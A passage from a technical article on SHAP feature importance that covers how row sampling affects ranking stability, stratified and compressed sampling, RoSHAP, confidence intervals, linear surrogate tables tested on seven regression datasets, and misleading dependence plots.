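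For a fixed number of explained rows, the percentage of the dataset they represent has little effect on the standard error. The standard error for 400 rows is only about 2.5% larger when they come from a million rows than when they come from 8,000. A rule of sampling 5% would require 50,000 rows from the million-row dataset, which may be far more than necessary, but would allow only 50 from a dataset of 1,000.

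The smaller percentages in the experiments may also have meant fewer rows, for instance because the margin of error varied, and this could explain the 5% threshold. Another possible explanation is that the models changed along with the samples.

### Explaining fewer rows or training on fewer rows

Bachmann does not specify in the abstract whether each subsample was used only to compute the explanations or also to train a new model. *Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as subsampling large datasets to compute SHAP values faster, which suggests that the model stayed fixed but does not confirm it.

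The two designs test different effects of sampling. If the model and the background rows stay fixed, each explained row keeps its SHAP value, and the sample affects only the average. Training a new model on each subsample can change the SHAP values themselves, because the model learns something different. A model trained on a million rows may pick up patterns that one trained on 400 cannot, so the gap between them could widen as the dataset grows. This would produce worse results at low percentages.

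In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of retraining by training classifiers on growing samples from five public datasets, starting with 16 rows, and always explaining the same held-out rows. With fewer than 128 training rows, the explanations varied greatly. Agreement improved with more data, both between different types of model and between versions of the same model trained on different parts of the sample. These results are a reason for caution about small training sets, but the study did not test what happens when an analyst has a model trained on a million rows and explains 100 of them.

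*Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) also covers retraining, but uses an attribution method called ExCIR instead of SHAP. On most datasets, models trained on 20% to 40% of the rows had nearly the same top eight features as models trained on all of them. Retraining took most of the running time.

Bachmann's results on skewed data would also make sense with a fixed model. In a linear model, a yes-or-no feature split evenly between the two answers has the same absolute SHAP value in every row, so sampling rows adds no error to its importance. In the same model, a random sample of 400 rows from a very large dataset gives a standard error of 3.8% of the feature's importance for a normally distributed feature, and about 7% for one with a long upper tail, such as a lognormal feature whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. A skewed target can have a similar effect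 if the model predicts very high values for a few rows, since those predictions usually come with large SHAP values.

### How many rows a ranking needs

To compare two features, an analyst needs the standard error of the difference between their importances. Both averages use the same rows, so the simplest method is to subtract one feature's absolute SHAP value from the other's in each row. If these differences have standard deviation $s_d$, the standard error of the gap is

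$$\text{SE}(I_a-I_b)=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

provided that the sample is a small part of the dataset. Suppose two features' importances differ by 0.03 and the row-wise differences have a standard deviation of 0.60:

| Explained rows | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.030 | 1 | 16% |
| 1,600 | 0.015 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 5 | less than one in a million |

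Slovin's formula gives about 400 rows here at a margin of 0.05, but one sample in six of that size would put the features in the wrong order. If the gap were 0.30, 400 rows would be more than enough. A sensible sample size therefore depends on the gap that matters and on how much the rows vary. An analyst can explain a few hundred rows first, calculate $s_d$ and then work out how many more are needed. Confirming a whole ranking requires a test that allows for many comparisons, such as the one by Goldwasser and Hooker.

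Using row-wise differences also makes the comparison more accurate. Suppose the absolute SHAP values of two features each have a standard deviation of 0.50, and the correlation between them is 0.28. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.60. Treating the two importances as independent would give 0.71 and make the ranking look less certain than it is.

These standard errors cover only the choice of explained rows, not the errors from sampling background rows or coalitions. Noise from sampling coalitions can also bias global importance upward, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel when we take absolute values. Suppose a feature's true SHAP value is zero in every row, but Kernel SHAP estimates it with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000 euros. The feature then gets a global importance of about 800 euros. The same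 noise hardly affects a feature whose true SHAP value is always 5,000 euros. Explaining more rows makes the importance estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Using more coalitions per row reduces it.

### Stable values and stable ranks

Bachmann describes the results as a U-shaped trade-off, with the most stable SHAP values in the middle of the ranking. The intensive-care study instead found the least stable ranks in the middle. The findings disagree partly because the studies measured different things.

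The top features can keep their ranks across samples more reliably than the middle features, even though their importances vary more. Suppose every feature's importance has a standard error of 4%, and the errors are independent. The top two features have importances of 60 and 45, and two middle features have 10.0 and 9.8. The top feature's importance varies about six times as much as that of either middle feature, but the gap between the top two is five times its standard error, so the top feature almost always stays first. The two middle features swap places in more than a third of samples.

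This explains only one arm of the U. Features at the bottom of the ranking have small SHAP values, which normally fluctuate little in absolute terms. They can fluctuate a lot relative to their size, but on that scale the top features would look stable. Ranking features by their signed average SHAP values could produce both arms, because features with large negative values would then rank last. The studies also sampled different things, since the intensive-care study redrew only the background rows.

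### Rare rows

A random sample can miss a small group of rows altogether. If a pattern occurs in 0.2% of rows, the chance that a sample of 400 contains none of them is

$$(1-0.002)^{400}\approx 0.45$$

Suppose 2,000 of a million flats are in listed buildings, and a linear model lowers its prediction by 50,000 euros for each of them. With the full dataset as background, listed status has a SHAP value of −49,900 euros for the listed flats and +100 euros for the others. The global importance of listed status is about 200 euros.

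About 45% of samples of 400 contain no listed flat. Every row then has a SHAP value of 100 euros for this feature, so the estimated importance is 100 euros with an estimated standard error of zero, and nothing in the sample shows that anything is missing. If the same 400 rows are also used as the background, the estimated importance is exactly zero. Another 36% of samples contain one listed flat, which gives an importance of about 225 euros. The rest contain two or more, which gives at least 350 euros.

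An importance of 200 euros is low, so missing the listed flats may not change the top of the ranking. It affects the plots more, because a beeswarm or dependence plot of a sample without listed flats cannot show that the model takes 50,000 euros off their predicted prices. A random sample needs about 1,500 rows to have a 95% chance of including at least one listed flat.

### Stratified and compressed samples

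If the analyst knows which group is rare, stratified sampling solves the problem. It divides the dataset into groups, called strata, samples each one separately and weights the results by the groups' true sizes. For global importance, the estimate is

$$\hat I_j=\sum_h w_h\,\bar a_{jh}$$

where $w_h$ is the share of all rows in stratum $h$, and $\bar a_{jh}$ is feature $j$'s mean absolute SHAP value among the sampled rows of that stratum. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) gives the general form of this estimator and applies it to the sampling of coalitions, but the arithmetic is the same for rows.

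A sample of 100 listed flats and 300 others recovers the importance of listed status correctly:

$$0.002\times 49{,}900+0.998\times 100\approx 200\ \text{euros}$$

Without the weights, the average over the same 400 rows would be 12,550 euros, more than sixty times the correct value. Where the SHAP values vary within strata, the most efficient plan is Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum a number of rows proportional to its size times its standard deviation. An analyst who also wants to see a rare group clearly in a plot can include more of its rows than this.

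Stratification cannot protect against a pattern that nobody suspects. A partial safeguard is to run the model once on every row, which takes far less computation than SHAP values, and put the rows with unusual predictions in their own stratum. This would still miss rows where large positive and negative SHAP values cancel.

Compression chooses a sample without predefined groups. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues developed the compress-then-explain method in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024), and Hwang and colleagues later tested it on background rows. The method selects rows by kernel thinning, which measures their mismatch with the full dataset as the largest difference between the two sets' averages of any one function from a broad class of smooth functions. The analyst can use the selected rows as background rows, explained rows or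 both.

Compression is meant to reduce error faster than random sampling, which improves slowly as rows are added. If a relative error of 10% takes 100 random rows, an error of 1% takes 10,000. Baniecki and colleagues tested four explanation methods on more than 50 datasets, comparing compressed and random samples whose size was the square root of the number of rows. Compression often matched the accuracy of random sampling with a half to a third as many rows. According to MCML (2025), the Munich research centre where two of the researchers work, compression made explanations 20% to 45% more accurate on five benchmark datasets and about 50% more consistent.

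Baniecki and colleagues also prove that the error in an averaged explanation is at most a constant times the mismatch between the two distributions. This worst-case limit does not guarantee that two features with similar importances will be ranked in the right order. A sample that closely matches the full dataset overall can still represent a rare group poorly. From a million flats, the method would select 1,000, and only two of these would be in listed buildings if that group were represented proportionally.

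*Accelerating the computation of Shapley effects for datasets with many observations* (2025) chooses smaller samples using methods that include hierarchical clustering and Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the chosen values evenly over each feature's distribution. On a well-known dataset of French insurance claims, these methods greatly reduced computing time without a significant loss of accuracy. The test concerned Shapley effects, which divide up the variance of the predictions, so it does not directly show how accurately such samples estimate mean absolute SHAP values.

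### RoSHAP

SHAP values for every row still describe only one trained model, and training on different data can change which features rank highest. In a study of cancer classification from gene measurements, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026, *RoSHAP*) trained models on three different splits of the data. All three classified the test cases perfectly, but their top three genes differed substantially.

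Their method, RoSHAP, repeats the whole analysis. Each run draws a bootstrap sample, meaning that it picks rows at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original dataset. The sample contains about 63% of the original rows, some of them more than once. The method trains a new model on it, computes SHAP values for the rows left out and adds up each feature's absolute values. After many runs, the score for feature $j$ is

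$$\text{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

Here $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which the feature's total is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the nonzero totals, and $s_j$ is now the standard deviation of the totals across runs. The fraction is the median multiplied by the ratio of median to standard deviation, so the score is highest for features whose totals are both large and consistent. A feature with a median of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and no zero totals scores 50. One with a median of 12, a standard deviation of 6 and zero totals in 10% of runs scores only 21.6, despite its higher median.

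Xiang and colleagues tested the score on simulated data with 600 rows and 1,000 features, of which only ten carried information about the outcome. They used boosted-tree classifiers and compared many refits, a few refits and a single one:

| Method | Informative features in the top 12 | Lowest rank of an informative feature |
|---|---|---|
| RoSHAP, 1,000 refits | 8 | 85 |
| RoSHAP, 10 refits | 8 | 317 |
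| SHAP on one model | 5 | 670 |

The paper's text reports four informative features for the single model, but its table lists a fifth in twelfth place. The single model gave zero importance to the most informative feature. This is not necessarily an error in SHAP, because a boosted-tree model with 1,000 features to choose from can leave one out. RoSHAP finds features that models trained on similar data tend to use, which is more relevant to someone choosing genes for expensive laboratory tests. For someone auditing a model already in use, that model's own SHAP values are the relevant ones.

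Ten refits take about a hundredth of the computing time of 1,000 refits. Xiang and colleagues justify using only ten by proving that a feature's total is approximately normally distributed, so a median and a standard deviation are enough to describe it. The proof assumes that the contributions from different rows are independent and that no small group of rows dominates the total.

The independence assumption is doubtful because all the rows in a run share one model. If that model ignores a feature, the feature's SHAP values are zero in every row. This happened to the two lowest-ranked informative features in 28% and 37% of the 1,000 runs. If the rows were independent, totals could be zero this often only if each row's value were almost always zero. The histograms of nonzero totals looked close to normal for most of the features shown, so the approximation may still work in practice. But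 the score divides by a standard deviation, which ten runs are too few to estimate precisely.

### Confidence intervals for mean absolute SHAP

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, also look beyond a single trained model. They construct confidence intervals for the mean absolute SHAP value that one would get by explaining the true regression function,

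$$\mu_0(x)=E[Y\mid X=x]$$

which gives the average outcome for cases with features $x$. For flats, this is the average sale price of all flats with the same recorded features. The target is a statement about the market, although it still concerns statistical associations and not causes.

Suppose true prices rise by 3,000 euros per square metre, but a linear model trained on limited data has learnt 3,200. If flats differ from the mean area by 20 m² on average, the true importance of area is 60,000 euros and the model's is 64,000. Computing SHAP values for a million flats gives a very narrow interval around 64,000, which is correct for the model but excludes the true value for the market.

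Whitehouse and colleagues show that the usual average over a model's SHAP values supports valid intervals for the true importance only if the model's typical error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of rows of data. Even a linear regression of the correct form does not learn that quickly. They therefore add two corrections. For two randomly chosen rows $X$ and $X'$, the corrected score has the form

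$$|\phi(X)|^q+\gamma\,[\psi(X,X')-\phi(X)]+\alpha\,[Y-\mu(X)]$$

The exponent $q$ is 1 for mean absolute SHAP and 2 for mean squared SHAP. In the first correction, $\phi(X)$ is an estimate of the SHAP value and $\psi(X,X')$ is the value computed with $X'$ as the only background row. The second correction uses the difference between the actual outcome $Y$ and the prediction $\mu(X)$, so the method requires actual sale prices, unlike ordinary SHAP calculations. The weights $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ also have to be estimated from the data. The final estimate averages the score over pairs of rows.

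The absolute value adds a difficulty because its graph has a sharp corner at zero, where the standard theory does not apply. Whitehouse and colleagues replace the corner with a smooth curve based on the hyperbolic tangent. They show how to tighten the smoothing as the dataset grows so that the interval is valid for the unsmoothed importance. Mean squared SHAP needs no smoothing because the square has no corner.

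The guarantee holds for large samples and requires that the feature combinations created by interventional SHAP can also occur in real data and are not too rare there. It therefore doesn't cover cases such as the earlier example with three kinds of flat, where a one-room flat never had a garden. Whitehouse and colleagues call the condition mild, but for two normally distributed features it fails once their correlation reaches 0.5. Many tables contain pairs of features with stronger correlations, such as the floor area of a flat and its number of rooms.

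## Seven regression datasets: stable rankings, uneven linear summaries

Global importance has no sign, however precisely an analyst estimates it. One way to get a direction is to fit a straight line to the predictions. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *ϕ-test*, which uses SHAP to pick the features and a linear regression to give each one a coefficient. They first posted the method in December 2025. In a later version, they call the output a φ-table and test it on seven regression datasets.

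### From a ranking to a regression table

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a regressor $f$, in most of the tests a random forest, on standardised features and a standardised target.
2. Compute SHAP values for a sample of rows, rank the features by global importance and keep the top few, usually five.
3. Fit a linear regression to the model's predictions, again standardised, using only those features. This is the linear surrogate, $g$.
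4. Report each feature's importance next to its coefficient, standard error, 95% interval and p-value. If the interval includes zero, the direction counts as ambiguous.
5. Report the surrogate's fidelity, and refit it on 40 bootstrap resamples to see how stable the coefficients are.

Fidelity is the share of the variance in the model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces:

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_r\big(f(x^{(r)})-g(x^{(r)})\big)^2}{\sum_r\big(f(x^{(r)})-\bar f\big)^2}$$

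where $\bar f$ is the average prediction. Actual outcomes appear nowhere in steps 2 to 5, so a coefficient with a tiny p-value is still a statement about the model.

### Importance without direction

Kim and colleagues prove that the most important feature can have a linear coefficient of zero. Take two independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the first of them symmetric around zero, and the model

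$$f(x_1,x_2)=a\,(x_1^2-1)+c\,x_2$$

The average prediction is zero because the average of $x_1^2$ is 1. The model is additive and the features are independent, so the SHAP value of each feature is its own term, and the global importances are

$$I_1=|a|\,E\big|x_1^2-1\big|,\qquad I_2=|c|\,E|x_2|$$

Making $a$ large enough puts $x_1$ first. The only exception is a feature that always equals 1 or −1, since its square never varies.

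For independent standardised features, the least-squares coefficient is the average product of the feature and the prediction:

$$\beta_1=E[x_1f]=a\big(E[x_1^3]-E[x_1]\big)+c\,E[x_1]\,E[x_2]=0$$

$$\beta_2=E[x_2f]=a\,E[x_2]\,E[x_1^2-1]+c\,E[x_2^2]=c$$

The average of $x_1^3$ is zero because the distribution of $x_1$ is symmetric around zero. With normally distributed features and $a=c=1$, the importances are about 0.97 for $x_1$ and 0.80 for $x_2$, the coefficients are 0 and 1, and the fidelity is one third. The coefficient of zero is correct because the prediction falls as $x_1$ rises towards zero, then rises as $x_1$ increases further. A dependence plot would show this U shape.

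The symmetry of $x_1$ matters. If $x_1$ instead follows a standardised exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, its average cube is 2 and the coefficient is $2a$. When $a$ is positive and there are enough rows, the coefficient's interval lies well above zero. Yet 63% of the rows are on the falling side of the U, where a slightly higher $x_1$ lowers the prediction. A clearly positive coefficient therefore does not show that the prediction rises with the feature for most rows.

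### Average occupancy in California

In the California housing data, Kim and colleagues found an important feature without a clear coefficient. They explained a random forest that predicts median house values and has an R² of 0.75 on actual values. The surrogate had a fidelity of 0.77.

| Feature | Global importance | Coefficient | 95% interval | Bootstrap stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 | 0.990 |
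| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 | 0.149 |
| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 | 0.980 |
| Longitude | 0.099 | −0.574 | −0.606 to −0.541 | 0.979 |
| House age | 0.081 | 0.146 | 0.133 to 0.158 | 0.968 |

Average occupancy, the number of people per household, ranks second, but its coefficient is close to zero and varies a lot between resamples. The model probably still has a consistent direction for this feature. In scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation Plots*, a boosted-tree model of the same data predicts lower prices on average as occupancy rises.

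The straight line may have missed this because of a few extreme rows. According to scikit-learn's *Compare the effect of different scalers on data with outliers*, average occupancy contains very large outliers. Suppose 1,000 blocks are spread evenly between two and four people per household, and the predicted price falls by 50,000 dollars for each extra person. Another block has 500 people per household but the same prediction as a block with four, because a tree model's predictions stay constant beyond its last split. The least-squares slope for all 1,001 blocks is about −170 dollars per person.

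That one block hardly affects the feature's global importance. The bootstrap shows its effect on the slope, because about 37% of resamples leave the block out, and in those the slope jumps back to −50,000 dollars. So the low stability score is a reason to look at the dependence plot, and perhaps to refit the line on the logarithm of occupancy, before calling the feature directionless.

The coefficients for latitude and longitude are also hard to compare with their importances. In a linear model with independent features, a standardised coefficient of 0.609 would give a normally distributed feature an importance of about 0.5, but latitude's importance is only 0.141. California runs from north-west to south-east, so latitude and longitude are strongly correlated. Each coefficient describes the effect of moving north or east with the other coordinate fixed, but between most real pairs of places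 both coordinates change and the two effects largely cancel.

The same caution applies where the line fits well. For heating loads in the Energy Efficiency data, the fidelity was 0.93 and all five intervals excluded zero. Relative compactness, which ranked last of the five by importance, had the second-largest coefficient, and the coefficient for surface area was negative. Roof area, surface area, height and compactness all describe the same building shapes, so few buildings differ in only one of these features.

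### Rankings from fifty rows

To test how many rows the ranking needs, Kim and colleagues computed it from 50, 100 and 300 rows and compared each result with a reference ranking from up to 600 rows. They repeated this for 20 random splits of each dataset. The table gives the results for 50 rows, along with two measures of the surrogate from a separate test with five features.

| Dataset | Rank correlation with reference | Share of top five in common | Fidelity | Coefficients with ambiguous direction |
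|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.976 | 0% |
| Air Quality | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.958 | 29% |
| Energy Efficiency | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.925 | 2% |
| California Housing | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.808 | 12% |
| Airfoil noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.630 | 0% |
| Concrete strength | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.613 | 0% |
| Bike Sharing | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.430 | 26% |

Fifty rows were nearly enough on all seven datasets. Some of this agreement is automatic, because two of the datasets have so few features that the "top five" includes all of them. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Combined Cycle Power Plant* (2014) has 9,568 rows but only four features, and the airfoil data has five.

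Rank correlation also falls only slightly when two adjacent features in the ranking swap places. With eight features, as in the California data, one such swap lowers it from 1 to 0.976, so an average of 0.99 would result if two neighbours swapped in about two out of five samples. For Air Quality, the figures are consistent with one of the top five features differing in eight of the 20 splits with 50 rows, and in six with 300. Its fifth and sixth features are presumably nearly tied.

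The gaps between the California importances help explain why so few rows were enough. For a normally distributed feature in a linear model, the standard error of global importance at 50 rows is about 11% of the importance itself, and most adjacent importances in that table differ by more than this.

The experiment does not test sampling on a table with a million rows and hundreds of features, where it is most tempting. With more features, more of them have nearly equal importance. The reference is also a small sample, drawn from the same pool of rows as the samples compared with it. If a pattern occurs in 0.2% of rows, there is a 30% chance that none of the 600 reference rows contains it. A ranking from 50 rows that misses the pattern could then agree perfectly with the reference. The experiment supports using a small sample for a short table with well-separated importances.

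### Why a line fails on Bike Sharing

Bike Sharing has a stable ranking but by far the lowest fidelity. When Kim and colleagues fitted the surrogate on 300 rows instead of 100, its fidelity on Bike Sharing stayed at about 0.44, and the share of ambiguous coefficients fell only from 48% to 43%. On the concrete data, that share fell from 17% to zero. Using seven features instead of three raised fidelity on Bike Sharing only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.46.

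The hour of the day causes most of the trouble. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bike Sharing* (2013) codes it as a number from 0 to 23, and the surrogate has a single coefficient for it. *GAMI-Net* (2020), which fits an interpretable neural network to the same data, ranks hour as the most important feature, with peaks around 8 a.m. and 5 p.m.

A line can miss such peaks almost completely. Suppose a model predicts 100 rentals for every hour of the day except 8 and 17, when it predicts 500. Hour then has a global importance of about 61 rentals, but the best-fitting line rises by only 0.7 rentals per hour and explains 0.2% of the variance. Real demand is lower at night than in the evening, so a line would explain rather more of its variance.

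The peaks also depend on whether it is a working day. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), they are sharper than average on working days and disappear on other days. The working-day feature has a small effect on its own there, but it ranks second in importance when interactions are included. *Effector* (2024), a Python package that searches for subgroups in which a feature has a more uniform effect, splits the hour effect first by working day, then splits non-working days by temperature and working days by year. A linear surrogate has no term for any of these combinations.

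Kim and colleagues also replaced the random forest with three other kinds of model. The table gives each model's R² on actual outcomes, followed by the fidelity of a five-feature surrogate.

| Dataset | Boosted trees | Neural network | Support vector regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing | 0.93, 0.44 | 0.78, 0.44 | 0.60, 0.59 |
| California Housing | 0.80, 0.77 | 0.74, 0.84 | 0.76, 0.80 |
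| Concrete strength | 0.91, 0.62 | 0.87, 0.67 | 0.86, 0.70 |
| Energy Efficiency | 0.996, 0.90 | 0.99, 0.93 | 0.98, 0.95 |

The boosted model predicts bike rentals very well, but a linear surrogate captures less than half of its behavior. In all four datasets, the most accurate model had the lowest surrogate fidelity and the least accurate had the highest, although some of the differences are small. The better models may have gained their accuracy from curves and interactions, which a linear surrogate leaves out. An analyst who chose a model for its surrogate's fidelity could easily pick the least accurate one.

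### High fidelity, unstable coefficients

A good fit does not guarantee reliable coefficients. Kim and colleagues show this with $f=x_1+x_2$, which a linear model fits perfectly, where the features are standardised and have correlation $\rho$. If sampling error slightly raises the measured association between $x_1$ and the prediction and lowers that of $x_2$ by the same amount, the resulting errors in the coefficients are $1/(1-\rho)$ times as large as the errors in the associations, or 100 times as large when $\rho=0.99$.

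Bike Sharing has a pair of features like this, the temperature and the "feels like" temperature. They may be why its coefficients became less certain as features were added. Between three features and five, the share of ambiguous directions rose from 0 to 26%, and the average interval width rose from 0.06 to 0.14. Air Quality, where the fidelity was 0.96 and 29% of directions were ambiguous, may have the same problem, since its features are readings from related gas sensors.

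Conversely, a linear summary can have stable coefficients but low fidelity. A line fitted to $f=ax+b(x^2-1)$, with $x$ symmetric and standardised, has the coefficient $a$ however large $b$ is. With only one feature, there is no correlation to magnify errors, but increasing $b$ can make the fidelity arbitrarily low. Similarly, every coefficient in the five-feature table for the concrete data had a clear direction, but the linear fit missed almost 40% of the variance in the predictions.

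### What the intervals leave out

The φ-table's intervals are calculated as if the analyst had chosen the features in advance, although SHAP selected them using the data. A feature near the cut-off may be in the table by luck, and including it changes the other coefficients, because each one describes a feature's effect with the rest of the table held fixed. The intervals can therefore be too narrow. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest resampling the whole procedure, including the selection step, as one way to account for it.

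Their first version used one half of the training data to choose the features and the other half to fit the line, so ordinary tests remained valid for the chosen features. It also added a regression step after the SHAP screening to select features further. That step made little difference to the accuracy of a linear model built on the selected features. On three of four datasets, boosted trees did exactly as well with the selected features as with the top five by global importance.

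Ignoring selection error matters less when the selected features vary little between samples. On the concrete data, practically every sample gives the same five features, so there is little selection error. There is more on Air Quality. The intervals also treat the trained model as fixed, so they exclude any change that retraining would bring.

### Fidelity to the model, not to the data

A linear surrogate can follow a model closely and still predict actual outcomes poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs, with an R² of 0.87. A linear surrogate of the network had a fidelity of 0.92, but its R² on actual costs was only 0.67. An ordinary linear regression on the same data reached 0.78, so someone who wanted a simple formula for insurance costs would have done better to fit one directly to the data.

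The surrogate did worse than expected from those figures. It would have scored about 0.80 if the network's errors had been unrelated to the part of its predictions that the line misses. The result shows that a faithful surrogate can do worse than a plain regression, but a gap this large may be unusual.

Fidelity is also an average over rows, and it can be much lower for some groups. Eshbaugh trained another network only on California homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution. Fidelity was about 0.65 in that range and in the top tenth, but 0.289 in the bottom tenth. Some of the drop may only reflect a narrow range of incomes, which leaves less variance for a line to reproduce. The surrogate's typical error in predicting actual prices was 0.13 above the network's in the bottom tenth, a smaller gap than the 0.20 in the middle. In the top tenth, which was also outside the training data,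 the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did, although fidelity was about the same as in the middle.

### Different Shapley methods, different top fives

The results above all depend on ranking features by interventional SHAP. Kim and colleagues also tried five alternatives on neural networks for five of the datasets, and counted how many of the top five features each shared with interventional SHAP. One was conditional SHAP, estimated by assuming that features are normally distributed. The others were SAGE, which divides up the model's predictive accuracy; Shapley effects, which divide up the variance of its predictions; a version of SHAP with a single baseline row; and Shapley–Taylor values, which also account for interactions between pairs of features.

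| Dataset | Overlap, conditional SHAP | Overlap, the other four | Fidelity, interventional top five | Fidelity, conditional top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Quality | 0.52 | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Bike Sharing | 0.62 | 0.62 to 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| California Housing | 0.68 | 0.74 to 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Concrete strength | 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Energy Efficiency | 0.70 | 0.78 to 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

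On average, the top five features under conditional SHAP included between 2.6 and 3.5 of the top five under interventional SHAP. For California, concrete and Energy Efficiency, which have eight features each, this is barely more than chance, since two random sets of five would share 3.1 features on average. Changing the definition of SHAP therefore altered the top five far more than cutting the sample from 600 rows to 50 did. But the two tests used different models, and some of the disagreement must be estimation error. The assumption of normality suits few of these columns, and Kim and colleagues do not report how closely two runs of interventional SHAP would have agreed.

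The different top-five feature sets gave surrogates of similar fidelity, except on the concrete data. Correlated features can replace one another in a linear surrogate, so either set can reproduce the predictions about equally well. An analyst who reports only fidelity would not notice that another definition of SHAP had put one or two different features in the table.

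## A plot that rises while the prediction falls

A linear surrogate gives each feature one slope for the whole dataset, while the dots in a dependence plot can follow a curve. The plot's vertical axis shows one feature's SHAP value, which can move in the opposite direction from the prediction. Readers often mistake the slope of the curve for the direction in which the prediction moves.

### Half of the interaction

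Take two independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_1x_2$$

Raising $x_1$ by one unit changes the prediction by $1+x_2$. The prediction therefore rises with $x_1$ in rows where $x_2$ is above −1 and falls in rows where it is below −1. The coalition values are:

| Known features | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| none | $0$ |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | $0$ |
| both | $x_1+x_1x_2$ |

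The product $x_1x_2$ averages zero unless both features are known, because they are independent and have mean zero. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(x_1-0)+\tfrac12(x_1+x_1x_2-0)=x_1+\frac{x_1x_2}{2}$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(x_1+x_1x_2-x_1)=\frac{x_1x_2}{2}$$

For rows with $x_2=-1.5$, this works out as follows:

| $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ | Prediction |
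|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |

Each extra unit of $x_1$ raises the SHAP value of $x_1$ by 0.25 but lowers the prediction by 0.5. The difference arises because the SHAP value of $x_2$ falls by 0.75, even though $x_2$ is the same in all three rows. The dependence plot for $x_2$ shows this fall only as vertical scatter at $x_2 = -1.5$.

The plot for $x_1$ has the wrong direction whenever $x_2$ is between −2 and −1, which is 14% of rows if $x_2$ has a standard normal distribution. In most other rows, the direction is right but the slope is wrong. At $x_2=1$, for example, the plotted value rises by 1.5 per unit of $x_1$, while the prediction rises by 2.

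Herren and colleagues give the general rule that, for independent features, a SHAP value contains the feature's own effect, half of each interaction with one other feature, a third of each interaction with two others, and so on. Interactions among more features can therefore mislead more. If the model were $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$, the plot for $x_1$ would rise while the prediction fell whenever $x_2x_3$ was between −3 and −1.

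*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) points out that, contrary to popular belief, SHAP values are unrelated to the gradient. The calculation replaces a row's values with background values, which may be far from the originals, so it doesn't measure the effect of a small change to the row.

### A heart-disease model and a patient's age

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) trained a boosted-tree model on heart-disease records from several hospitals. The model gives each patient a score and classifies those with positive scores as sick.

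In their scenario, a doctor wants to know how the model uses age, not how age affects the heart. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value of age is −0.22. On a dependence plot of the whole dataset, the SHAP values rise with age and reach about zero at 53. The doctor might draw three conclusions:

- Stability: similar patients of about this age have similar SHAP values for age.
- Extrapolation: this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53.
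- Monotonicity: predicted risk rises with age.

Stability roughly holds for this model, since most patients around age 43 have SHAP values between −0.3 and −0.1. It fails for a random forest that Günther and colleagues trained on the same data with trees of unlimited depth. They picked a patient and the 50 most similar patients, and found both positive and negative SHAP values at nearly the same age.

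Günther and colleagues call the SHAP values of a row $x_0$ locally stable in a region $U$ if, for every feature $j$ and every row $x$ in the region,

$$|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x_0)|\le\varepsilon_j$$

Since SHAP values add up to the prediction minus a constant, no prediction in the region can then differ from $f(x_0)$ by more than the sum of the tolerances $\varepsilon_j$. So if the model gives two similar patients very different scores, their SHAP values must differ too. With small enough tolerances, stable SHAP values also count as informative in the sense of the group's 2025 paper.

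The other two conclusions can fail even when the SHAP values are stable. For the boosted model, Günther and colleagues found a patient whose neighbours on the plot form a rising pattern. When they varied only this patient's age and ran the model again, the score fell as age increased.

The dots on the plot belong to different patients, so moving from a dot at age 43 to one at 53 usually changes other features as well. When one patient's age changes, the SHAP values of the other features can also change, which the age plot does not show. Günther and colleagues suggest that exercise-induced angina (chest pain brought on by exertion) might be involved. If the model treats angina as a warning sign only at certain ages, part of the effect of age goes into the SHAP value of angina.

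Their evidence is that the SHAP value of angina ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 among similar patients who all had angina. Some other feature must affect this value, but it need not be age. Recomputing all of the patient's SHAP values at each age would be a direct check. The changes in these values must add up to the change in the score, so they would show which features offset the rise in the SHAP value of age.

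### Why the plot is exact for additive models

An additive model is a constant plus one function per feature:

$$f(x)=c+\sum_j g_j(x_j)$$

As in a linear model, each feature adds the same amount to every coalition under interventional SHAP. Its SHAP value is therefore its function minus the function's background average, written $\bar g_i$:

$$\phi_i=g_i(x_i)-\bar g_i$$

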